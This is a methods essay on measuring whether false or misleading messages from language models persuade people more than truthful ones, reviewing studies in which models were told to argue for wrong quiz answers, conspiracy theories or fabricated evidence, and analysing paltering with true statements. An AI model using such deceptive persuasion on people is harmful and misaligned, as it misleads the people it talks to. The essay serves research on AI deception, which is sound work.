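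If the only receiver is one language model, the *r* terms disappear. Running the model a thousand times reduces the noise in its ratings, but there is still only one receiver, so the result applies only to that model.

### Looking at each pair

An average can hide differences between pairs. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, reanalysed a study of whether people think it more acceptable to reveal a secret if the wrongdoing was intentional. The average ratings were 3.20 for intentional acts and 2.55 for unintentional ones, but nearly half the 20 pairs of stories showed no such effect. The largest difference was in a pair about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people would reveal the self-harm to get the man help rather than to punish an intentional wrong. In a deception experiment, an unusually large effect in one pair could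 similarly help the researcher find a remaining confound, such as an alarming detail that appears only in the false message.

An average effect near zero can be misleading too. In another study that Simonsohn reanalysed, participants chose Black partners about equally often whether the partner stood in an expansive or a constricted pose (22% and 23%). But the pose had a significant effect, in one direction or the other, for about half the individual partners.

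Estimated effects would differ between pairs by chance alone, so Simonsohn's plots also show how much variation to expect if every pair had the same true effect. In the example with 28 pairs and 300 receivers, each pair's estimated effect has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even if every true effect were 2 points, the smallest estimate would typically be around −5 and the largest around 9.

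Simonsohn disagrees with the usual advice to use large samples of stimuli. He argues that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations for an effect, and that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations. This is a reasonable way to show that falsehood can change belief in some carefully matched messages. But the number of pairs still matters when researchers estimate how much an AI model's false messages change belief on average, because that estimate also covers messages nobody tested. A mixed model can't replace careful selection. If the researcher discarded the most vivid falsehoods because they were hard to match, the mixed model will estimate the average effect of the less vivid ones.

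A replication should also use new message pairs, because reusing the original 28 with new receivers repeats whatever was peculiar about those pairs. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new set of stimuli, often a larger one.

### Should a receiver see both versions?

Showing each receiver both versions of a message keeps their opinion of the topic from affecting the comparison. But someone who has just read that engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge in 2024 will notice when the next message gives the year as 2019. The second rating will measure how the receiver resolved the contradiction, and they may well guess the purpose of the experiment.

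Showing each receiver both versions also improves precision only slightly. If half the variance of *e* comes from receivers' opinions of particular subjects, this would remove that half. But with 28 pairs, 300 receivers and the same number of ratings, the standard error would fall only from 1.74 to 1.68, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between pairs. Asking for each receiver's belief before the message removes much of the same variation without showing them the other version.

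Rotating the versions is therefore better, and Judd and colleagues call this a counterbalanced design. The researcher makes two lists. List A has the false message for half the pairs and the truthful one for the rest, and list B has the reverse. The researcher randomly assigns each receiver a list and a message order. Each receiver reads equal numbers of false and truthful messages, but never both members of a pair. If there are more pairs than one person can read, each receiver gets a random selection from their list, with equal numbers of each version. A third version, such as a placebo edit, needs a third list.

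Rotation doesn't prevent one message from affecting the next. A receiver who catches one falsehood may distrust everything that follows, including the truthful messages. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the analysis using only the first message each receiver read, though this estimate will be much less precise.

### Adjusting for the differences that remain

Suppose the false messages are 3 words longer on average and each extra word raises belief by 0.08 points. Length then accounts for 0.24 points of the measured effect, and adding word count to the mixed model removes this amount. Judd and colleagues recommend subtracting the average from such a feature before entering it in the model. The average should be taken across all the messages, because subtracting a separate average for each version would erase the length difference that the researcher wants to adjust for.

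If the pairs are closely matched, the messages in each pair differ too little in length to show how length affects belief, so an estimate from a pilot test may be better. With only 28 pairs, adjusting for many features adds noise that outweighs the bias it removes. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study, and choosing the adjustments after seeing the results lets the researcher pick a convenient answer.

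Using an embedding of the whole message to adjust for everything at once may leave messages in one group with no counterpart in the other, because the embedding also reflects whether the message has the false date or the true one. Feldman and colleagues describe an extreme case of this problem.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, simulated two groups of documents that typically had different mixes of topics. The mix of topics also affected the outcome. Using a summary of the full text, a statistical model could place 99.98% of documents in a group with more than 90% confidence. This fell to 1.7% when the researchers deleted the words that defined the groups before making the summary. The true effect was 0.5, and the estimate with no adjustment had an error of 0.11. A common adjustment, which gives more weight to documents that are unusual for their group,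 had an average error of 0.09 with the full text and 0.009 with the words deleted.

Neubrander and colleagues also tried erasing all information in the summary that a linear rule could use to predict the group. This gave the same error as no adjustment. A feature such as length can bias the comparison only if it differs between the groups, and in that case it also helps to predict the group. Erasing everything that predicts the group therefore removes the information needed for the adjustment. Feldman and colleagues proposed removing information about the attribute from the embedding, which may have the same weakness.

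For the bridge messages, the researcher could hide the dates and the number of cracks before computing the embeddings. This works when the false content is confined to a few known words, but it is much harder when the whole argument is misleading. The number of blanks can also reveal which version is which if one message has more than the other. Neubrander and colleagues also warn that the hidden words may contain information the adjustment needs. With well-matched pairs, adjusting for a few counted features is safer.

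### Refusals after random assignment

Random assignment makes the two groups of receivers alike on average, but dropping receivers because of something that happened after assignment can make the groups differ again. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Of 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals, 46.7% dropped cases or adjusted for variables in a way that risked this bias.

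In conversations, a model may refuse or concede only after it has begun talking with the receiver. Suppose half the receivers are sceptics, whose belief moves 4 points towards whatever the model argues, and half are trusting, whose belief moves 16. The average shift is 10 points whether the claim is true or false, so falsehood has no effect. Now suppose the model gives up in 40% of its conversations with sceptics when it argues for something false, and belief doesn't move in those conversations.

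| Analysis of 100 receivers per group | False side | Truthful side | Apparent effect of falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop conversations where the model gave up | 11.5 | 10 | +1.5 |
| Keep everyone | 9.2 | 10 | −0.8 |

Dropping the failures makes falsehood look persuasive because it removes 20 sceptics from one side only. Keeping everyone, called an intention-to-treat analysis, preserves the random comparison, though it measures the effect of the instruction to deceive. This should usually be the primary result, with the analysis of completed conversations beside it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a persuasion experiment this way, with a primary analysis of 1,523 participants and a second analysis of 1,470 that excludes silent chats.

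Refusals can also affect comparisons between models. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. The rankings agreed only weakly, and models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement by about a quarter. Five of the seven academic studies behind these tests don't mention refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, which shows how persuasive a model is in use, then repeated the analysis without refusals, which shows how persuasive it is when it does the task.

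The same problem arises if researchers drop receivers who found a message unconvincing, stopped reading or failed a question about its content, since the version they read may have affected all three. An attention check before the first message avoids this problem. Danry and colleagues used one and let only receivers who passed continue.

### What to decide in advance and what to report

Before collecting data, the researcher should write down:

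- the primary comparison, including whether the truthful variant is opposing or same-conclusion, and whether the outcome is final belief, belief shift or change in odds;
- the number of pairs and receivers, with the assumed variation between pairs;
- the matching margins, and the rules for discarding pairs;
- the terms in the mixed model, any adjustments, and what to drop if the software can't fit it;
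- how to count refusals, concessions and unfinished conversations.

The report should include the full text of every pair, its measured differences in length and other features, and its effect with a confidence interval. It should also list the discarded pairs, with the reason for each. Danry and colleagues, for instance, generated explanations for 40 headlines and used 28 of the headlines. They first excluded explanations whose truth didn't match what the condition required, then dropped others at random to balance the set. The first step could have favored some kinds of headline, and readers would need to see the headlines it removed to judge whether it did. Psychologists seldom document how they choose their materials, so *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn and two colleagues, 2025) provides a form for disclosing this.

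## What have experiments with truthful and false messages found, and how well were they matched?

Five recent studies compare false or misleading messages from language models with more truthful ones, and their results seem to conflict. Deceptive explanations of news headlines changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, but arguments for and against conspiracy theories were about equally persuasive. Telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, but telling another to use only true facts made it much less persuasive. None of the studies fully matched the two kinds of message, and only some had both kinds argue for the same conclusion.

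### Messages that argue for opposite conclusions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, made the most explicit attempt to match wording. The paper is the published version of their 2024 preprint and focuses on news headlines. GPT-3, an early language model, completed the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" for each headline. The researchers kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. They compared the two sets on word count, sentiment, grade level and subjectivity, and roughly balanced how many explanations in each set logically supported their verdict.

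Of the 589 participants who rated headlines, 300 saw explanations and 289 saw only the labels "true" and "false". Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones on a 1-to-5 scale (regression coefficients, β). The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest that novelty and emotional content made the deceptive explanations more persuasive, but they had not directly matched the explanations on either.

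Their methods section describes a regression that assumes independent errors, but the notes under their tables report standard errors clustered by participant and by headline, which allows for repeated ratings by the same participant and of the same headline. If the notes are right, the result is more reliable than the methods section implies.

The preprint by Danry and colleagues has the honest and deceptive labels swapped in its black-box example, so a participant who correctly came to believe that flight recorders are orange would count as deceived. If the experiment included this item, one of its 28 trivia pairs was scored backwards. If the item had a typical effect, the error would shrink the measured difference for trivia to 26/28, or 93%, of its real size. The main results would not change. The researchers missed the mistake even though each had checked the explanations independently,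 after instruction from a professional fact-checker.

Liu and colleagues matched the instructions given to the model but not the wording of its messages. In their main experiment, 354 quiz-takers, who earned money for right answers, chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The two prompts differed in a single word, "CORRECT" or "WRONG".

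Costello and colleagues also used parallel prompts. In their second experiment, which used GPT-4o with its usual safeguards, they found no significant advantage for either side, as in the first. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −3.59 to 1.65.

The size of individual belief changes also differed, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory produced more small changes.

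### How much room belief had to move

Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. But they would often have chosen the right answer anyway, because some of the questions were easy. In one, the choices for the first person to land on the moon were Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong".

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. If Claude's messages had had no effect, quiz-takers would have chosen the answer it argued for about 70.2% of the time when that answer was right and 29.8% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 40.4 percentage points. The actual gap was 42.9 points, only 2.5 points larger.

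This baseline is approximate because some questions asked for forecasts. For those, Claude was instructed to treat the answer it thought most likely as correct, so its "truthful" advice was sincere but could turn out wrong. Comparing quiz-takers' accuracy with that of the people who worked alone avoids this problem.

Deception looks stronger on that measure, since it lowered accuracy by 15.1 points while truthful persuasion raised it by 12.2. But truthful persuasion could have raised accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while deceptive persuasion could have lowered it by up to 70.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using questions that about half of people get right. The two effects are almost the same size when measured as changes in odds. Truthful persuasion multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.99, and deceptive persuasion divided them by 1.92.

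The headline experiment has the same problem, because Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved and ignored the direction. The starting ratings can still be roughly estimated from the averages. False headlines averaged 1.61 after an honest explanation, with an average change of 0.39, so their earlier average was at most 2.00. They averaged 2.64 after a deceptive explanation, with an average change of 0.68, so their earlier average was at least 1.96. If the two groups of ratings started out alike, the starting average was between 1.96 and 2.00. Participants therefore already doubted the false headlines, and their ratings could fall by only about one point after an honest explanation but rise by about three after a deceptive one. The same reasoning puts the starting average for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30.

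The table shows these results on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the average movement, the most an average receiver could have moved in that direction, and the first as a percentage of the second.

| Comparison | Movement towards the falsehood | Movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues, false headlines | 17.0 of 75 (23%) | 9.8 of 25 (39%) |
| Danry and colleagues, true headlines | 23.5 of 57 (41%) | 13.5 of 43 (31%) |
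| Liu and colleagues, Claude | 15.1 of 70.2 (22%) | 12.2 of 29.8 (41%) |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek | 17.5 of 75.3 (23%) | 8.3 of 24.7 (34%) |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | 13.6 of 45 (30%) | 12.1 of 55 (22%) |

The false side moved people further in all five rows when measured in points, but the true side did better in three of them when measured as a share of the available room. Percentages can exaggerate the effect of whichever side has little room left, so they don't settle the question either. A finding that changes direction with the scale is poor evidence that either falsehood or truth persuades better. The true headlines are the strongest case for a deceptive advantage, because participants started near the middle and the false side led on both measures.

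The conspiracy experiments handled starting beliefs best. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, and the average rating was 55. Even so, someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, which may partly explain why there were few large increases.

### Other differences between the two sides

In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory gave the conversation a higher rating for information that was new to them than people who heard arguments against one (6.15 and 5.14 out of 10). They also rated the arguments as stronger (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5) and the model as more collaborative.

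If novelty helps to persuade, the false side had an advantage, and falsity itself may have made its arguments less persuasive even though the two sides tied in average belief change. But the ratings are hard to interpret, because participants gave them after the conversation and may have rated the model highly because it agreed with their suspicions. The pattern also didn't hold throughout. When Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, across all four experiments, the overall rating of the AI was 0.23 standard deviations higher for the side arguing against the theories.

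Liu and colleagues also examined conviction, but to learn why Claude persuaded people more often than paid human persuaders did, by about 8 percentage points. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. It used fewer hedges and, perhaps surprisingly, fewer boosters, but more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the extreme of a scale. In a model that included five features of the text, only maximizers accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage, about 1.4 percentage points.

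Liu and colleagues caution that maximizers may be a proxy for other features of Claude's writing. The analysis also compares Claude with people, so it doesn't show whether Claude sounded more certain when arguing for right answers or for wrong ones. A difference in conviction between its truthful and deceptive messages could still explain part of the difference in their effects.

Each quiz-taker received both truthful and deceptive messages, and they grew wary. With each further question, the rate at which they followed Claude's deceptive advice fell by 1.58 percentage points, while the rate for truthful advice did not decline significantly. Once participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of that gap is probably because well-informed or stubborn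 participants are more likely to resist in the first place. But a truthful message that follows an obvious lie from the same adviser is not equivalent to the same message on its own, and these results describe an adviser that misled people about half the time.

### The same conclusion with truer evidence

The third experiment by Costello and colleagues comes closer to isolating what a sender gains by lying. The researchers required the model to use accurate arguments and no longer allowed it to invent evidence. The effect of arguing for the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. Arguing against them still lowered belief by 11.0 points, not significantly less than before.

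The figures of 11.9 and 4.55 come from separately recruited samples, so random assignment doesn't rule out differences between the participants as an explanation for the gap. Participants averaged 59 years old in the second experiment and 48 in the third. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they label all its results exploratory. However, a sample that was simply harder to persuade should have resisted arguments on both sides, and the effect of arguing against the theories fell by only about 2 points. The researchers also found no reliable link between age and how much people's beliefs changed.

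Although nobody matched the conversations, the model wrote about 1,250 words per conversation in both experiments. It made an average of 12.6 specific, checkable claims about the theory in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third, counting both sides of the argument. A shortage of words or claims is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

In 14.8% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory and belief fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. If the model had always argued for the theory as instructed, and had been as persuasive as it was in those other conversations, the effect would have fallen from 11.9 to 7.8 instead of to 4.55. By this calculation, changing sides explains about 3.3 points of the 7.4-point drop, and less persuasive arguments explain the other 4.1. Costello and colleagues attribute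 the drop largely to the model changing sides, but that explains slightly less than half of it.

They also compared the two sides using only conversations in which the model would have argued either side. Arguing for the theories was 3.09 points less effective than arguing against them (confidence interval −6.12 to −0.06). Requiring true claims seems to give the true side an advantage that it lacked before, though the interval almost reaches zero. This comparison includes only theories that the model would defend truthfully, which are probably those with the most true evidence in their favor, so the remaining effect may be larger than it would be for a typical conspiracy theory.

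Accuracy may not fully explain the other 4.1 points. Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of conversations that covered the theories with the highest average accuracy in each experiment.

| Experiment | All conversations for the theory | Most accurate quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First: safeguards removed | +13.6 | +10.7 |
| Second: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | +11.5 |
| Third: told to be accurate | +4.55 | +5.12 |

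When the model was allowed to lie but mostly didn't, it persuaded people almost as well as usual. When it was told to be accurate, even its most accurate conversations were less than half as persuasive. If false claims caused most of the persuasion, the gap in the second row should be much larger.

The instruction may have changed something besides truth, for example by leading the model to add caveats or concede points to the other side. The accurate conversations in the second experiment may also have been about theories that many true facts support. Conversations were not randomly assigned to be accurate, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. The most accurate quarter in the third experiment may also include some conversations where the model switched sides.

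### Telling a model to fabricate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried the reverse instruction. In three experiments, 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured agreement with a policy position, which isn't true or false in the way a claim about a bridge inspection is. The claims supporting a position can be false, though, and the researchers had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them.

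The number of checkable claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Models prompted to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models simply asked to be persuasive. Across eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between all the experimental conditions. A prompt that adds claims probably changes other things too, so 0.30 may not be the causal effect of one claim. The association is still a good reason to match messages on the number of claims as well as the number of words. If a false message has five more claims than its truthful variant, the extra claims alone could add 1.5 points.

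The most persuasive conditions also tended to be the least accurate. When researchers prompted one version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Falsehoods might have made the model more persuasive, or the model might have run out of facts as it made more claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower with fabrication, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.157). They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion and not its cause.

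This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in persuasion of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points. Going from all true claims to all false claims would raise the share by 100 percentage points, about 40 times the increase in this test. If the effect of false claims grows in proportion to their share, the result is compatible with fabrication increasing persuasion by as much as 11 points or greatly reducing it. A better test would first confirm that the model was lying.

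Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their conditions and found no link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. This analysis uses much more of their data, but it is correlational because the conditions with more false claims also used different models, training and prompts.

### A factual control with the same topic, stance and length

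Of the five studies, *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the design most like a same-conclusion variant. The researchers sorted deceptive arguments written by language models into eight strategies, including manipulating information, exploiting uncertainty and misusing authority. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write a new argument for each strategy on both sides of ten policy questions, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat.

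A control group read arguments that supported the same positions using only factual information, such as verifiable statistics and confirmed cases. A tenth group read arguments that combined three strategies. Every argument was about 250 to 300 words long. The 602 participants, about 60 in each group, rated their agreement with ten claims on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after reading.

The arguments for each strategy and the factual control have the same topic, conclusion and approximate length, and one model wrote them all. They can still differ in tone and in the number and strength of their claims. An argument that uses emotional manipulation is meant to be more emotional than a list of facts, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole strategy, not just its false content. Some strategies also rely on concealment or ambiguity, so an argument could mislead without containing any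 false sentences.

Each strategy also has only 20 arguments, one for each side of each topic, so an unusually good or bad text could be mistaken for an effect of the strategy. Yeo and colleagues' power calculation gave a minimum of 80 participants. They had many more, but extra participants can't make up for a small sample of texts.

One of their main findings is that deceptive arguments changed opinions much more when they opposed the participant's initial view, especially if they manipulated information or exploited uncertainty. This compares deceptive arguments with each other, so it doesn't show how much deception adds to an argument's effect. The comparison is also uneven because someone who starts at 6 on a 7-point agreement scale can move only one point toward agreement but five toward disagreement.

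They also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. Some found an argument persuasive because its overall story was plausible, even though they distrusted its statistics. If that is common, researchers should match the two messages on coherence as well as on the number of facts they cite.

### Why the results conflict

The table compares the studies, with separate rows for the two kinds of comparison in the conspiracy experiments.

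| Study | Comparison | Kept the same | Main differences left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Honest and deceptive explanations of a headline | Headline; average length, sentiment, grade level and subjectivity | Conclusion, novelty, emotion, detail, room to move | Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 more on a five-point scale |
| Liu and colleagues | Arguing for the right or wrong quiz answer | Question set, model and nearly the whole prompt | Conclusion, wording, room to move | Accuracy up 12.2 points or down 15.1 |
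| Costello and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | Arguing for or against a conspiracy theory | Model and prompt; uncertain participants | Conclusion, novelty, perceived strength | About equal, at 12 to 14 points each way |
| Costello and colleagues, experiments 2 and 3 | Arguing for a theory with or without a truth requirement | Conclusion assigned; similar length and number of claims | Separate samples, model changing sides, perhaps caveats | 11.9 points without, 4.55 with |
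| Hackenburg and colleagues | Information prompt with or without fabrication | Model and assigned conclusion | Wording; hardly any difference in accuracy | No significant change |
| Yeo and colleagues | Deceptive strategies and a factual control | Topic, conclusion, model, approximate length | Tone, strength and number of claims | Opinions moved most when deceptive arguments opposed the reader's view |

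The studies in the first three rows compare messages on opposite sides of a question, and most of the disagreement between their results could come from receivers' starting beliefs. People who already lean towards the truth have more room on the scale to move away from it than towards it, so a lie moves them more points. When Costello and colleagues recruited people near the middle of the scale, the difference mostly disappeared.

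It may also matter whether receivers can find the flaw in a false argument. Jones and colleagues used reasoning puzzles, where a reader can sometimes catch a mistake by working through the steps. A reader can't check an invented fact about a secret government program that way. Their models tended to be more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the headline experiment, deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less effective when they didn't logically support their verdict.

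The size of truth's advantage also depends on which outcome is measured. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theories cut the share of people who would post in favor of them by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for them raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any of the four models, and none of the increases was significant. With three of those models, arguing for and against the theories had changed private belief by broadly similar amounts, but a study that measured only sharing would have found a large advantage for truth.

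The conflict between the truth requirement and the fabrication test is harder to explain. The truth requirement cut the share of false claims by about 17 percentage points, nearly seven times the change that Hackenburg and colleagues achieved, so it should have a larger effect. But even at the top of their confidence interval, a 17-point change would change persuasion by only about 1.9 points, less than half of the 4.1 points that remain after allowing for the model changing sides.

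One explanation is that the order to be accurate also made the model's arguments more cautious. Another is that falsehoods help some causes more than others. Most political positions have true facts in their favor, so a model that stops inventing evidence can easily cite those instead. But 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories were rated false in fact-checks, and a model arguing for one of those has much less true evidence to cite. An experiment could test the second explanation by having one model argue, with and without a truth requirement, for conclusions that differ in how much true evidence supports them.

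## What is the honest control when every sentence is true, or when the deception takes a whole conversation?

Some misleading messages contain no false statement to correct. A seller might truthfully say that a car "passed its last inspection" but not mention that a mechanic later found an engine fault. The buyer may well conclude that the engine is sound.

Psychologists call this paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as actively using true statements to create a misleading impression. A lie by commission uses false statements, while a lie by omission is failing to disclose something relevant, such as by staying silent when a car buyer says the engine must be fine.

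### How well paltering works

In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the researchers prompted the students to ask whether the buyer planned to use it commercially. Every buyer did, but only some admitted it. Some claimed to be planning housing, and others paltered, meaning they tried to mislead with true statements, beginning their answer with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

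| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter and the lie did not differ significantly on either measure. But each group had fewer than 30 sellers, and the 95% confidence interval for the price difference runs from about $3.8 million lower after a lie to $1.3 million higher.

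One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page on who collected the data for *Artful Paltering*. On it, three of the four other researchers say that Gino did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

The buyers spoke freely within their instructions, so their wording wasn't matched. A later online experiment by Rogers and colleagues came much closer. The buyer's palter was "I have only ever developed properties for residential use before." The honest reply was "No, I intend to develop the property for commercial use", and the lie replaced "No" with "Yes" and "commercial" with "residential". All three are ten words long. However, before asking any questions, the researchers revealed what the buyer had known. They then measured only how ethical and trustworthy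 the buyer seemed, so the experiment doesn't show how the three replies affected belief.

### Why correcting the facts does nothing

Every claim in the car message is true, so correcting it claim by claim would leave it unchanged. Costello and colleagues describe this problem as a gap between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion. Even when they told their model to be accurate, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories, apparently by paltering.

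Tests of language models have largely neglected this kind of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks. All of them test whether models make things up, but only nine test omission. Three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none makes them its main subject. Shi and colleagues explain that to test for omission, researchers have to specify what the model should have said, and to test for misleading truths, they have to judge what a reader would infer.

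Writing an honest control requires the same two judgements, about whether an omission matters and whether it was meant to mislead. Any message about a car leaves out nearly everything about it, so the researcher needs a rule for which omissions count. When Asad and colleagues labelled deceptive answers, they counted withheld information only if the evidence pointed to an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. An experiment that measures only the receiver can ignore intent and use a pilot test. Readers see the message and say what they think of the engine and what they would pay for the car, then learn about the fault and answer again. The omission matters if their answers change a lot.

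### Three ways to repair the car message

Suppose the seller's whole message is "The car passed its last inspection in May. It has dark blue seats and matching carpets." The missing fact is "A mechanic found an engine fault in June." Adding it makes the honest message 24 words instead of 16, or 50% longer. An experimenter can make the lengths equal again in at least three ways.

| Repair | Misleading message | Honest message | Words in each |
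|---|---|---|---|
| Cut irrelevant text from the honest version | Original | Inspection, then engine fault | 16 |
| Add irrelevant text to the misleading version | Original, plus "The owner's manual is in the glove compartment" | Original, plus engine fault | 24 |
| Reword the misleading claim | Original | "The car passed its brake inspection in May", then seats and carpets | 16 |

Creating the honest version by cutting text leaves the misleading message exactly as the seller sent it, which suits a study of real messages. But the honest version no longer mentions the seats and carpets, which some buyers may have liked, and a message containing only mechanical facts may make the seller seem more knowledgeable. The cut text can be treated as irrelevant only if a pilot test shows that removing it doesn't change what readers think of the engine.

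With padding, the two messages differ only in their last sentence, but nobody sent the padded message. The extra detail could dilute the claim about the inspection, or it could make the message more convincing, since people tend to trust longer explanations. Showing the unpadded original to a third group would measure the effect of the padding.

Both fixes also leave a difference in candor. A seller who volunteers a fault may seem more honest about everything else, and adjusting the word count won't change that.

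The third repair is possible if the inspection covered only the brakes. It changes one word and gives no hint of bad news, so the tone stays the same. The reworded message no longer implies that the engine is sound, but the buyer still doesn't know about the fault.

Because of this, the third repair measures something different from the other two. Suppose readers rate how likely the engine is to be sound, and (to invent some numbers) they give 75 after the original message, 62 after the reworded one and 20 after the one that discloses the fault. The gap between the misleading message and full disclosure is 55 points, but only 13 of those (75 − 62) come from the misleading implication. The other 42 come from not hearing about the fault, and would also occur if the seller never mentioned the inspection. A researcher should report 55 as the effect of replacing the original message with full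 disclosure, and 13 as the effect of the misleading implication alone.

### Crossing true sentences with true impressions

A two-by-two design separates the truth of the sentences from the truth of the overall impression. Suppose the mechanic who found the fault in June also changed the oil. Every message starts with "The car passed its last inspection in May", and the table gives the second sentence.

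| | True impression: the engine has a fault | False impression: the engine is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence true | "A mechanic found an engine fault in June." | "A mechanic changed the engine oil in June." |
| One sentence false | "A mechanic found an engine fault in July." | "A mechanic found no engine fault in June." |

All four sentences have eight words. Each comparison isolates something different:

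- **Top row:** the effect of choosing which facts to mention, since neither message contains a false sentence.
- **Right-hand column:** what a sender gains by stating a falsehood instead of implying it. The lie is also more direct, so part of any difference may come from that.
- **Left-hand column:** whether a false detail matters when the reader still reaches the right conclusion. A reader who can't check the month should respond in nearly the same way to both messages.
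- **Bottom row:** how much the effect of a false sentence depends on what it leads the reader to conclude.

The land experiment had three of these four combinations. It lacked a buyer who said something false but left the right impression.

Averaging over the rows or columns can be misleading. Suppose belief that the engine is sound is 20 after either message in the left column, 70 after the palter and 80 after the lie. A false sentence then raises belief by 5 points on average, but by 0 in the left column and 10 in the right. A wrong month is also a much smaller falsehood than an invented clean result, so it makes more sense to report the comparisons separately.

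Whether a message is misleading depends on the impression readers form, so the researcher can't classify it from its text alone and needs readers to rate it. If the same ratings both sort the messages into columns and serve as the outcome, the test is circular and the columns are certain to differ, so a separate group of readers should do the sorting. Measuring a second outcome, such as the price that receivers would pay, would show whether the impression also affects decisions.

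### When the receiver can reply

A buyer who hears about the engine fault will probably ask what the repair would cost, while one who hears only about the inspection might ask for a discount. By the second turn, the honest and misleading sellers are answering different questions. Every message after the first depends on the receiver's replies, so a researcher can't match two whole conversations in advance. The researcher has four main options.

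| Option | What stays matched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match only the first message | Everything in that message | The rest of the conversation is missing or unmatched |
| Script every turn | All the sender's messages | The sender can't respond to what the receiver says |
| Replay one receiver's conversation to another | The whole transcript, apart from the edits | The reader is a bystander |
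| Match the senders' instructions | The sender and its task | Length, subject and tone can all differ |

Matching only the first message may lose less of a conversation's effect than it seems to. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person, compared with 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% credible interval from 58% to 101%. These arguments were truthful, though, and a deceptive sender might depend more on later turns, where it can invent answers to the receiver's doubts.

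Tailored messages can still be matched in advance, because they depend only on what the participant wrote beforehand. A model can write both versions for each person, a checker can approve the pair, and the researcher can then randomly choose which one the person sees. If the conversation continues, the researcher can ask for a rating after the first message and another at the end. The first rating gives a matched comparison, while the second also reflects the rest of the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, a 2026 paper, used repeated ratings during conversations with an AI. However, answering the same question repeatedly may make people think harder about it.

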